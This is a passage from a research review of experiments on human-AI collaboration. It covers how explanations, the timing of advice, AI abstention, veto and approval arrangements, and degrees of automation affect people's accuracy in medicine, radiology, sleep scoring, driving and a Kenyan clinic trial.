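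Xu and colleagues suggest a different rule for doctors. The system would give a short reason in routine cases and show more evidence, such as similar photos or conflicting features, when the doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. The dropout experiment gives some support for this, since people spent more time on the AI's suggestion when it disagreed with them. The extra evidence would also appear while it could still change the decision. The rule wouldn't help when the doctor and the AI made the same mistake, so those cases would need another check, such as a second reader.

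The kind of detail also matters, because evidence that people can inspect gives them a chance to disagree with the AI, while a longer argument for its answer gives them more reasons to agree. Showing only the evidence worked in the fact-checking experiment *Human-AI Complementarity*. For a mole, the evidence might be labelled photos of both melanomas and harmless moles. The similar photos in the experiment by Xu and colleagues all had the diagnosis the AI gave, so they could only support its answer.

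A hospital that keeps a doctor in charge to catch the AI's mistakes shouldn't judge explanations by average accuracy. Among the medical students, explanations raised average accuracy by about three points. But when the AI was wrong, explanations lowered the students' chance of a correct diagnosis from 14.3% to 9.4%.

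## Experiments on when the AI should give its advice

The medical students who read GPT-4o's explanations had all estimated the diagnosis themselves before they saw its answer, which doctors in a hospital may not do. People who decide first usually follow the AI less, whether it is right or wrong, and often find it less useful. Designers also have to decide whether the AI should offer advice unasked while people are doing other work, and whether it should sometimes give no advice.

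### Before or after the first look

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven of them saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's output and could then change their answers. For each finding, the AI gave a confidence figure, and a red triangle appeared if it was 60% or more.

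| | AI shown at once | Own view first |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that the radiologist also marked | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| X-rays on which the radiologist found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

*Only for findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree.

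Most of these differences are uncertain because there were so few radiologists. The clearest evidence that the AI's flags influenced people comes from the red triangle, which appeared at 60% confidence. A finding with 59% confidence is almost as likely to be real as one with 60%, so a sharp rise in diagnoses at 60% must come largely from the triangle. Diagnoses rose at that point by 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the AI's output at once and by 11 points among those who had already given their own view.

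The order mattered mainly for less serious findings. When the AI flagged something that needed immediate care, the two groups marked it about equally often (67% and 65%). For other flagged findings, the rates were 76% and 65%. The radiologists may have looked harder for anything life-threatening, regardless of what was on the screen.

Those who decided first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers. These 70 made up about 5% of the answers on which they had disagreed with the AI. That was probably too few, because the two groups' final agreement rates and accuracy imply that the AI was right, as judged by the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists, in roughly two thirds of the disagreements that remained.

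Overall accuracy was 91% when radiologists saw the AI's advice at once, 90% when they formed their own view first, and 94% for the AI alone. These figures are less informative than they look because only 7% of the possible findings were present, so marking nothing would have been right 93% of the time. The two groups also missed similar shares of real findings (16% and 17%), so the experiment doesn't show that radiologists performed better with one order than the other.

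A smaller study found the same tendency to stick with a first view. Health Imaging's *Is a sequential or independent decision-support AI workflow more effective?* describes how three radiologists read 500 breast ultrasound images. AI advice changed their assessments much less when it came after their own reading. The researchers suspected confirmation bias, which means looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks.

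Not every experiment has found an effect of order. Fogliato and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which asking people for a prediction first improved performance slightly, but they found no difference between the orders in their own earlier experiment with a similar task. Both experiments used lay people, whose first opinions may have been weaker than those of radiologists.

### Summaries that come first

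Online shops face the same choice of order when they place an AI summary above or below customer reviews. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash, and asked them to imagine buying each one for a friend. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and once more after reading the other. The researchers rewrote real summaries by hand to make a positive and a negative version of each.

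The researchers estimated that a summary moved ratings in its own direction by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by 0.4 points when it came after them. A negative summary shown first had the strongest effect, about 1.5 points. The reviews had a similar influence in either position. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, the reviews had more influence.

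Participants consistently ranked the reviews as more helpful, even though a summary sometimes changed their ratings more. Asking users which source they relied on would therefore be a poor way to choose the layout.

The experiment had no right or wrong ratings, so it can't show whether people judged the products better in one order. The researchers also made the summaries and reviews contradict each other more openly than they usually would in a shop. Still, a summary contains only what someone has taken from the reviews. Putting the reviews first gives more weight to the original evidence, but takes up some of the time the summary should save.

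### Sleep scoring with early or late advice

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) varied timing and transparency in one experiment. Eight professional sleep scorers took part, each with at least four years' experience in sleep diagnostics. Sleep scorers mark events in overnight recordings of brain waves, breathing and other signals. In this experiment they marked the start of each arousal, a brief disturbance of sleep that doctors count when they diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea.

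Each scorer scored about three hours of recorded sleep in each of four conditions, in random order. In two conditions, the scorer saw the AI's suggestions from the start. In the other two, the scorer marked the whole recording alone and then reviewed it with the suggestions as a quality check. In each pair, one condition showed only the suggestions (a "black box"), while the other (a "white box") also showed the AI's confidence over time, the threshold for making a suggestion, and the signals that had influenced the AI most.

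To score the results, the researchers used F1, which takes account of both missed events and false marks:

F1 = 2 × correct marks / (2 × correct marks + false marks + missed arousals)

A perfect score is 1. The table compares marks with those experts at the hospital made during routine work. The AI had learned from the same kind of marks on other patients.

| Condition | Median session | Team's F1 | AI's F1 | Team's F1 as a share of the AI's |
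|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start, black box | 18 minutes | 0.58 | 0.74 | 78% |
| From the start, white box | 36 minutes | 0.54 | 0.64 | 84% |
| Quality check, black box | 38 minutes | 0.52 | 0.75 | 69% |
| Quality check, white box | 66 minutes | 0.59 | 0.66 | 90% |

Kraft and colleagues report that transparency improved performance in the quality check by about 30%, based on comparing the 90% in the last column with the 69%. The team's F1 rose much less, from 0.52 to 0.59. When the AI helped from the start, the team's F1 was lower in the white-box condition than in the black-box one.

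Another problem with the calculation is that each condition used a different patient's recording, which all eight scorers saw. Dividing the team's score by the AI's was meant to correct for differences between recordings, but the AI happened to do worse on both white-box recordings, which would raise the ratio even if the scorers did no better. The teams' average F1 was about 0.57 in the white-box conditions and 0.55 in the black-box ones, so most of the apparent benefit of transparency comes from the AI's weaker results.

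The effect of timing was clearer in the number of arousals marked per recording, which matters more to doctors than the exact position of each one. Teams usually marked fewer than the hospital's experts did. The quality check reduced this undercount by about 24 percentage points on average. The undercount was smallest (14%) with the white-box quality check and largest (43%) with black-box help at the start.

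This improvement may come more from how people used the quality check than from better judgement. Scorers added many of the AI's suggestions to their own marks but seldom deleted a mark. Half of them deleted nothing in the white-box check, and only one deleted anything in the black-box check. Adding marks helps people who mark too few, but one scorer working alone had already marked more arousals than the hospital (212 compared with 160), and marked 311 after seeing the suggestions.

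Whether the AI improved accuracy depends on whose marks count as correct. The researchers used two standards: the hospital's marks, and a consensus that combined those with the eight scorers' unaided marks. They could compare scorers with and without help only in the quality checks, where everyone had first worked alone.

| Average F1 in the quality checks | Scorer alone | Scorer with AI | AI alone |
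|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by the hospital's marks | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Judged by the consensus | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The AI clearly helped scorers when their work was judged against the hospital's standard, but not when it was judged against the consensus. The average scorer found 64 of the 76 consensus arousals with the AI, up from 53 without it, but false marks also rose from 61 to 90. The AI seems to have moved people towards the hospital's style of scoring without making them better at telling real arousals from false ones.

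Neither standard is neutral, because the AI had learned from one and the other came largely from the participants' marks. The scorers agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. A hospital that is confident in the standard the AI learned from might still value the greater consistency that the AI brought. The AI was set to suggest too many arousals so that it would miss few. With a stricter setting, the AI alone would have had an F1 of 0.59 against the consensus.

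The quality check and the explanations each roughly doubled the length of a session. Some of the extra time for explanations arose because the experiment required people to study them. Several scorers got faster with practice, but a second pass through hours of recording will always take time.

Six of the eight preferred having the AI from the start, though one warned that this could tempt newcomers. The scorer with the 311 marks looked only at the places the AI had suggested and finished in five minutes, the shortest session of all. This scorer's marks in that session were also closer to the hospital's than anyone else's, because the AI did well on that recording. A scorer who works this way would miss every arousal that the AI missed.

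### Making people think first

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's is one form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system to make people think about the problem before they accept advice. Other forms show the advice only on request or make people wait for it.

Fogliato and colleagues report that, in an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), cognitive forcing made people less likely to rely on wrong advice but also reduced their trust in the AI and willingness to work with it. More generally, cognitive forcing has improved performance in experiments but slowed decisions.

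The veterinary radiologists reacted similarly. Those who decided first rated the AI's effect on their speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group, although they were no slower. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished diagnosis feels like an interruption. The radiologist has to stop and reconsider it, usually without changing it.

This dislike matters because people may stop using a system they find annoying, and then its advice can't help them. But satisfaction is a misleading goal, because a radiologist who has just reached a diagnosis may rate the AI as useless when it agrees, even though the agreement is some evidence that the diagnosis is right.

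Fogliato and colleagues propose requiring extra effort only where it is likely to matter. Radiologists would see the AI's advice immediately, but if they disagreed with it on a serious finding, they would have to write down a reason or ask a colleague. The researchers did not test this in their experiment. The requirement would make disagreeing more work than agreeing, which could increase over-reliance, especially if people already fear contradicting a recommendation, as McLaughlin and Spiess suggest. Also requiring a reason for a random sample of agreements would make the burden more even.

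### Advice that nobody asked for

When an AI gives advice only on request, people can avoid it by not asking. But search engines and writing assistants increasingly show advice automatically, sometimes before the user has formed a view. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examines both arrangements in five experiments with 3,132 people.

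Participants answered six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so that the AI's answers would nearly always be wrong. In the first experiment, 36% of responses were "I don't know" when people had no AI and 6% when they could ask one. In a repeat with AI answers prepared in advance, the shares were 44% and 3%.

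In three further experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows how often people declined in two of these experiments, one where they could request AI answers and one where the answers appeared automatically.

| | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| On request, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
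| On request, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Automatic, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| Automatic, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

Automatic advice had much the same effect as advice on request. One reason is that people asked for most of the advice they could get, and hiding advice behind a button does little to protect independent judgement if people press it almost every time. In the experiment with advice on request, they consulted the AI on 5.3 of the six questions when no money was at stake and on 4.5 when it was.

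The AI also made people more confident. In the experiment that measured confidence, when no money was at stake, average ratings rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100 with AI available, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Putting money at stake made people consult the AI less and raised the share of correct answers to 17%, still well below the 33% for people with money at stake but no AI.

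These results exaggerate the harm in everyday use, because the researchers selected questions that the AI would get wrong. Newer models often answered all but the hardest of them correctly. Participants who had used such models may have had good reason to expect a right answer, and it makes sense to decline to answer less often when the AI is reliable. Still, it is worrying that participants had so little doubt. A doctor who says "I don't know" might order another test or ask a colleague, and a confident wrong answer from the AI removes the reason to do either.

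Advice can also interrupt people at a bad moment, so that they lose their line of thought and have to find it again later. Irrelevant suggestions make this worse. One veterinary radiologist complained of spending time looking for something that turned out not to be there. However, the people answering the film questions had no other task to interrupt, and the radiologists received advice at a fixed point in each case, so neither experiment can show whether a suggestion should wait for a natural break, such as the end of a paragraph or a finished piece of code. The answer will also depend on urgency, since a driver who has to take back control can't wait for a convenient moment.

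### When the AI gives no advice

An AI that withholds some of its advice interrupts less and can avoid cases where it is likely to be wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess made a theoretical case for this, but the benefit depends on how people treat the remaining advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in an online experiment with 455 people, reported in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*.

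Participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. The experiment went like this:

1. The participant chooses an option and rates their confidence.
2. The AI recommends an option and explains why, or the screen says "No advice available."
3. The participant keeps or changes the choice, without ever learning whether it was right.

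For one group, the AI gave no advice on two randomly chosen decisions of the middle four. This group was told that the AI gave advice when its input would be beneficial. For the other group, the AI gave advice every time. In the last two decisions, both groups received sound advice that differed from their first choice, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to it.

| Self-rated financial skill | AI always advised | AI sometimes silent |
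|---|---|---|
| Top 30% of participants | 38% switched | 53% switched |
| Everyone else | 73% switched | 68% switched |

The AI's silence had a more favourable effect on people who considered themselves skilled than on everyone else, and the difference was statistically significant. The small drop among everyone else could be due to chance. The skilled group rated their own skill without being tested, so the result concerns confidence more than expertise.

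Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people get tired of comparing the AI's advice with their own judgement, and that they have less of this work to do if the AI is sometimes silent. When the AI always advised, confident people accepted less of its advice as the session went on, even though all of it was sound. This decline was smaller when the AI was occasionally silent. The evidence for tiredness is weaker, because participants rated their mental effort only at the end, when those who had accepted more advice may have remembered the task as easier.

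The comparison group's experience could also explain the gain. When the AI stayed silent for one group, it recommended one of the two good options to the comparison group, even to participants who had already picked the other. A confident person with a sound answer might see this as a mistake and trust the AI less afterwards. In that case, the gain would come from leaving out pointless corrections rather than from silence itself. The instructions may also have helped, because people who believe that an AI speaks only when it can help have a reason to take its advice more seriously.

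All the AI's advice in this experiment was sound, so accepting more of it could not do harm. If an AI makes mistakes, people who accept more of its advice could also accept more wrong advice. Wolczynski and colleagues report exploratory evidence that silence led confident people to accept more advice that improved their decisions. They didn't test whether silence would help these people reject bad advice.

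Because the AI's silences were random, the experiment also didn't measure the gain from withholding its worst answers. A real system would need a reliable way to identify those answers. If it had one, its silence might also make people more willing to admit that they don't know. The film experiments didn't test this, because their AI always gave an answer.

### Choosing the timing

If speed matters most, giving advice from the start is the safer choice, though how much time it saves depends on the task. Early advice roughly halved session times for the sleep scorers, who otherwise had to go through hours of recording twice. It saved the veterinary radiologists no measurable time, because looking at one X-ray again is quick.

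The formula from the explanation experiments gives a rough estimate of when immediate advice improves accuracy. On findings where radiologists usually agree, showing the AI's advice immediately raised accuracy by 2 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4 points when it was wrong. Immediate advice would therefore be better on average if the AI was right more than 4/(2 + 4), or about 67%, of the time. These figures are uncertain, and the threshold could be very different for other kinds of work. In general, early advice suits an AI that is clearly better than the person using it, but is a poor choice where the AI's rare mistakes are the main concern.

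When the aim is independent judgement, people should record their own view before they see the AI's. This applies to training, to checks on the AI's quality and to any case where a doctor is meant to catch the AI's errors. Kraft and colleagues reach a similar compromise for sleep clinics, in which the AI helps early with routine recordings and serves as a later quality check for audits, teaching and difficult cases.

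An independent view is of little use if people then ignore disagreements with the AI. The veterinary radiologists who decided first kept their answers in about 95% of these disagreements. When they marked something that the AI hadn't flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the other group. The tiebreak arrangement in *Beyond AI advice* avoids this problem by automatically passing disagreements to a second person. A hospital could do this only for serious findings, to limit the demand on the second radiologist's time.

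## Experiments on who decides and how control returns to the human

Sending disagreements to a second person takes the final say away from the first. An organisation can also let people approve each of the AI's actions, veto them, adjust them a little, or decide some cases and leave the rest to the AI. These arrangements fail in different ways. Experiments on automation suggest that the more of the work a machine does, the worse people perform when it breaks down and they have to take over.

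### What happens when nobody responds

Suppose an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, calculates that the dose should go up. A hospital could give the nurse control in at least four ways:

| Arrangement | What the nurse can do | If the nurse does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Confirm or reject each change | The dose stays the same |
| Veto | Cancel the change within 30 seconds | The dose goes up |
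| Bounded adjustment | Alter the pump's dose by up to 10% | The pump's dose applies |
| Assignment | Decide alone for some patients, while the pump decides for the others | Only the pump's patients get a new dose |

If a nurse checks every change the pump proposes, requiring her approval gives the same result as letting her veto changes. The two differ when she is busy with another patient, because unchecked changes go ahead under a veto but not under approval. Whether they should go ahead depends on the same trade-off as giving fuller explanations. If a wrong change does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, a veto is better only if the pump is right more than 9/(1 + 9), or 90%, of the time.

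The calculation assumes that the nurse is equally careful under both arrangements, but requiring her approval doesn't guarantee care. In the dropout experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people had to enter every final answer themselves, yet they often spent very little time on the AI's suggestion. A nurse who confirms changes out of habit lets through the same mistakes as one who never uses her veto, and she takes longer to do it.

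### Small adjustments

People often refuse to use an algorithm once they have seen it make mistakes, even if it makes smaller ones than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether a little control would change their minds. In the first of three studies, 288 people estimated how 20 high school students had ranked on a maths test, on a percentile scale. They knew nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. A statistical model was available, and the researchers told everyone that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants faced one of four arrangements:

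- use the model's estimates unchanged, or not at all;
- use the model and adjust each estimate by up to 10 percentiles, or not use it;
- use the model and overrule 10 of its 20 estimates, or not use it;
- see every estimate and use it as much or as little as they liked.

People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could modify its estimates, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. In the second study, how much they could adjust the estimates made little difference to their choice, so they seemed to want some control but not necessarily much. In the third, people who could modify the model were more satisfied and more likely to choose an algorithm again. Those with a limit on their adjustments were about as satisfied as those without one, and they made better forecasts after receiving feedback.

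Accuracy rose even though earlier research had found that people's adjustments often make an algorithm's forecasts worse. One reason is that limiting the adjustments also limits how much error they can add. If the model is off by 17.5 percentiles on average, someone who adjusts each estimate by at most 10 can't have an average error above 27.5. The other reason is that people who rejected the model made their forecasts without seeing its estimates, so they got no help from it.

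That second reason makes the study a better guide to optional tools than to advice already on a doctor's screen. A limit on adjustments also prevents people from correcting large errors. If a typing mistake in a student's record puts the model's estimate 40 percentiles too low, a 10-point adjustment won't fix it.

### Why good predictions didn't help radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists and AI should seldom work on the same case, as they do when a radiologist adjusts the AI's estimate. In their experiment, 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability that chest X-rays showed various abnormalities. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The researchers judged accuracy against the average judgement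 of five chest specialists.

The AI, an image classifier first published in 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their estimates about 18% closer to them, but their estimates didn't become more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI was not given, reduced their average error by 4%.

The AI's average effect was close to zero because it helped radiologists in some cases and worsened their performance in others. They did better when the AI predicted a very low probability of an abnormality, and worse when the predicted probability was in the middle of the range.

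To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence perfectly. They worked with log-odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25, and the log-odds is the logarithm of that number. Independent pieces of evidence simply add up on this scale. The formula that best described the radiologists was:

New log-odds = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × the AI's evidence

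A perfect reasoner would give both terms a weight of 1, so the radiologists underused the AI. This mistake alone couldn't have made them worse, because even a partial correction is an improvement. But they also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same image.

Suppose an abnormality appears on 10% of X-rays. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 20% chance that it is real. The AI analyses the same shadow and gives 40%. Because 40% is well above 10%, she treats it as new evidence for the abnormality, and by the formula her estimate rises to about 32%. But if the AI usually gives 60% or more when such a shadow is real, its 40% is a reason to lower her estimate. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that radiologists who ignored this overlap in evidence would move their estimates in the wrong direction in 22.5% of their assessments.

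The researchers then calculated whether the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist with the AI's help should decide each case, given the AI's prediction. They looked at airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, and set the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. If a missed case costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should take on up to 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The assignment that minimises the cost of errors would be more accurate than having radiologists read every image, and would save $4.90 worth of radiologists' time per patient.

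The researchers calculated the policy's results from the experiment, and no radiologist has worked under it. Radiologists who know that the AI passes on only the cases it is unsure about might read them differently. Training might also teach them to combine the two sources properly, and joint decisions would then be the best option far more often. A hospital that requires a doctor to decide every case could not use the policy.

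### Who should do the assigning

Under that policy, the AI's prediction determines who gets each case. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, tested whether people could make that decision instead. In their two main studies, 902 people classified photos of everyday objects and animals, choosing from ten labels. In one arrangement, people could pass a photo to the AI without seeing its answer, and in the other, the AI passed photos to them. The team outperformed the AI alone only when the AI decided which photos to pass on.

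The AI gives each answer a score that estimates its chance of being right, while people have to rely on their own sense of what they know. The sensible rule is to keep a photo when sure of the answer and pass it on when unsure. People who were taught this rule followed it diligently, but their results improved only slightly because they were often sure of wrong answers and unsure of right ones.

An invented example shows how much it matters which photos a person hands to the AI. Working alone, she would label 70 of 100 photos correctly and the AI would label 75 correctly. She hands over 30. If these are exactly the 30 she would get wrong, and the AI gets only half of them right, the team scores 85. If she picks the 30 at random, she can expect to get 49 of the remaining 70 right and the AI to get 22 or 23 of its 30 right. That totals 71 or 72, less than the 75 the AI would get alone.

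Fügener and colleagues found little or no reluctance to use the AI, so the extra control that worked for Dietvorst and colleagues probably wouldn't have helped here. Expertise may not help much either. Fügener's team chose a task that needs no training, but they cite earlier work in which training barely improved people's ability to judge their own knowledge.

### Before or after seeing the answer

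People may find it easier to judge an AI they have watched for a while. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with 16 AI agents, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The games had two kinds of question, each of which gave the players a different kind of control.

In the first kind, a moderator read out a series of clues, and any human or AI could buzz in with an answer. A wrong answer could lose the team points and shut it out of the question. The AI answered as soon as it buzzed, so nobody had time to veto its answer, and the only control was to mute it for the rest of the game. One AI buzzed early and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the answer was "Christ", and its team asked to mute it immediately.

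Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting. The researchers estimate that these teams captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But they chose the best moment only 9% of the time, and 73% of the decisions came too late. Muting can't prevent the first mistakes if people use it only after they have seen enough of them.

In the second kind of question, the team gave its own answer, saw the answers, confidence and explanations of two AIs, and then made a final choice.

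| Answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer, without AI | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI for each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

These teams achieved synergy by a wide margin, unlike the radiologists. The questions probably helped, because their writers designed them so that humans and AI would struggle with different things. Players may also recognise the right answer when they see it, which would make checking easy. The teams learned with practice too. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one in 27% of cases at the start of the tournament and 75% by the end.

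Players most often said they changed an answer because the AIs agreed with each other. Agreement between an AI and the team could also mislead players. When one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, the team missed the right answer 64.5% of the time. The radiologists made a related mistake when they counted evidence from the same image twice. Agreement between two sources is less reassuring if they tend to make the same errors.

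The tournament can't show whether it is better to control an AI before or after seeing its answer, because teams muted AIs on one kind of question and accepted answers on the other, and the two kinds had different penalties and amounts of time. Gor and colleagues also observed the players' choices rather than assigning them, so the reasons players gave may not be what changed their results.

### The price of more automation

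In all of these experiments, the AI keeps working even when it is wrong, but a machine can also stop altogether and leave a person to do its job. Researchers pooled 18 experiments, in fields such as process control and aviation, that compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it took over a later stage of the work or did more within a stage. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

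Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, counting only statistically significant differences. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is +1 if every step up in automation goes with a higher result and −1 if every step up goes with a lower one.

| Outcome | Studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
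|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 |

With more automation, people performed better on routine tasks and had less work, but they performed worse after a breakdown. Some researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. It probably happens because people who no longer make the decisions lose track of what is going on, as Bainbridge had argued. The evidence for that explanation is weaker, because four of the 11 studies found no effect on situation awareness and two found an improvement.

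The trade-off looked much steeper when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. But the individual results suggest that the −0.90 comes from only two of the six experiments. The findings are a reasonable argument for leaving people some part in choosing actions, but not strong evidence of a sharp boundary.

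The correlations also don't measure the size of the losses. A hospital or airline would have to weigh a small gain in every hour of normal work against a large loss in the rare hour when the system fails. The failures in these experiments were complete breakdowns, which are easy to notice. A machine that keeps running but does the wrong thing could be harder to deal with.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who ran the nuclear simulator experiments on transparency, object that the trade-off may not apply to complex workplaces. In a 2020 paper, they reported that it did not appear when licensed operators worked with different degrees of automation in a realistic plant simulator. Their objection is relevant to the pooled experiments, because students took part in all but four of them and only three used experts. The pooled results showed no sign that experts differed from students, but three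 studies are too few to be sure.

A control room has procedures, alarms and several trained people, any of which might make up for one person's loss of awareness. That is a good reason not to apply the laboratory correlations directly to a power plant, but it doesn't show that operators can easily take over from a highly automated system. Researchers can seldom recruit many licensed crews, so a realistic experiment could easily miss a moderate effect.

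### Shifting control during the work

A system can also hand tasks back and forth as conditions change, so that people stay involved. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies of this approach, known as adaptive automation. It improved task performance (Hedges' *g* of about 0.35) and safety-related measures (about 0.30), and made the work feel less demanding. Johnson argues that adaptive automation reduces the trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures.

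The evidence for this is fairly weak. The estimates are approximate, and the comparison group mixes fixed automation with no automation, so a gain over the whole group may not be a gain over fixed automation. Most of the safety measures were laboratory proxies, such as situation awareness scores. None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term.

The results are more useful for deciding when control should change hands. Gains were largest when the system responded to the operator's state, such as signs of overload, and smallest and least consistent when it stepped in after the operator's performance had slipped. Some operators worried about "being taken over" when they faltered, which made the work more stressful. Johnson also cites experiments in which people under high stress were more confident when they could shift control themselves.

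### Taking back the wheel

A driver may have only seconds to take back control from an automated car. In a typical simulator experiment, the car drives itself while the driver reads or watches a video. When the car reaches something it can't handle, such as a blocked lane, it signals that the driver must resume control, which is called a takeover request. Researchers measure how long the driver takes to steer, brake or grip the wheel.

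In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take back control from an automated car. They took longer when they were holding a phone or tablet, when they were looking away from the road, and when they hadn't experienced a takeover earlier in the experiment. They also responded more slowly to a purely visual warning than to a sound or vibration.

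Drivers took over faster when the situation was more urgent, so the average takeover time is a poor guide to how much time they need. Many experiments give drivers only a few seconds before a crash, so slow responses can hardly occur. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) let drivers take over without time pressure, the drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds. Drivers busy with another task were slower, and their times varied more.

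Taking the wheel mostly requires moving one's hands and eyes, which takes less time than understanding the traffic. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judged their speeds. Placement improved with clip length up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while speed judgements were still improving at 20 seconds.

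At 120 km/h, a car travels about 90 metres in 2.7 seconds and 400 metres in 12 seconds. A driver who brakes within three seconds may avoid the obstacle ahead but could still swerve into a car she hasn't noticed. Drivers on the road may need longer than the participants, who only had to watch clips and didn't have to put down a phone or steer.

Takeover time measures only when a driver starts to act, so researchers also need to record what happens next, such as whether she checks her mirrors or leaves enough room for other cars. Designers can give drivers more time to take over when a problem is known in advance, such as roadworks on the car's map. A sensor can fail without warning, in which case the car has to slow down or stay in its lane while the driver works out what is happening.

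## Randomised trials in clinics and courts

Randomised trials at work have real consequences, whereas drivers in a simulator know they can't be hurt and the medical students who took advice from GPT-4o had no real patients to harm. Participants in these trials are trained staff who use the system for weeks alongside their other duties and may be too busy to read what it shows them. But researchers usually compare a whole system with no system, so if results improve, they can't tell whether the cause was the advice, its timing, the explanation or the managers who urged people to use it.

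In Kenyan clinics, clinicians with AI made fewer errors in their notes, but neither of the two trials showed that patients recovered better. In American courts, a risk score changed judges' decisions only slightly.

### Finding the right moment to warn

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. In February 2024 Penda gave its clinicians an AI tool that commented on a visit when they clicked a button. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored its advice even when it was right. Penda then rebuilt the tool to run by itself. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the new version, AI Consult, and a trial of it.

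AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o each time a clinician finishes one of five parts of the patient's record: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines. The clinician then sees one of three colours:

- Green is a tick, meaning no concerns.
- Yellow is a bell that the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red is a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before going on.

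A warning comes with a reason and a suggested action, but the clinician can always leave the decision as it is.

Penda first ran the check only when the patient was about to leave for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. Penda solved that problem by moving the check to the end of each part of the record. But acknowledging a red warning about an earlier part then triggered a check of the part the clinician was still writing, which led to more red warnings about unfinished notes. Engineers removed that trigger. They also cut the average response time to under three seconds, after staff observing clinicians found that advice was arriving late.

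Penda also adjusted the thresholds for warnings. Early versions gave red warnings for many gaps in the patient's history. Clinicians who get too many warnings start to ignore them, so Penda relaxed that standard but kept the red warning for missing vital signs. It added the green tick because clinicians had been waiting to see whether a warning was coming.

These lessons are useful to designers, but Penda learned them from testing and feedback. It didn't randomly assign clinicians to different triggers or thresholds, so nobody knows how much each change helped.

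### Fewer errors, at least on paper

Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study compared 57 clinicians who had it with 49 who didn't, over nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. The first month was for getting used to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had AI.

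| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction in main period | Errors avoided per 100 visits, main period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient history | 17% | 32% | 8.8 |
| Tests | 14% | 10% | 3.6 |
| Diagnosis | 6%* | 16% | 5.5 |
| Treatment | 4%* | 13% | 7.2 |

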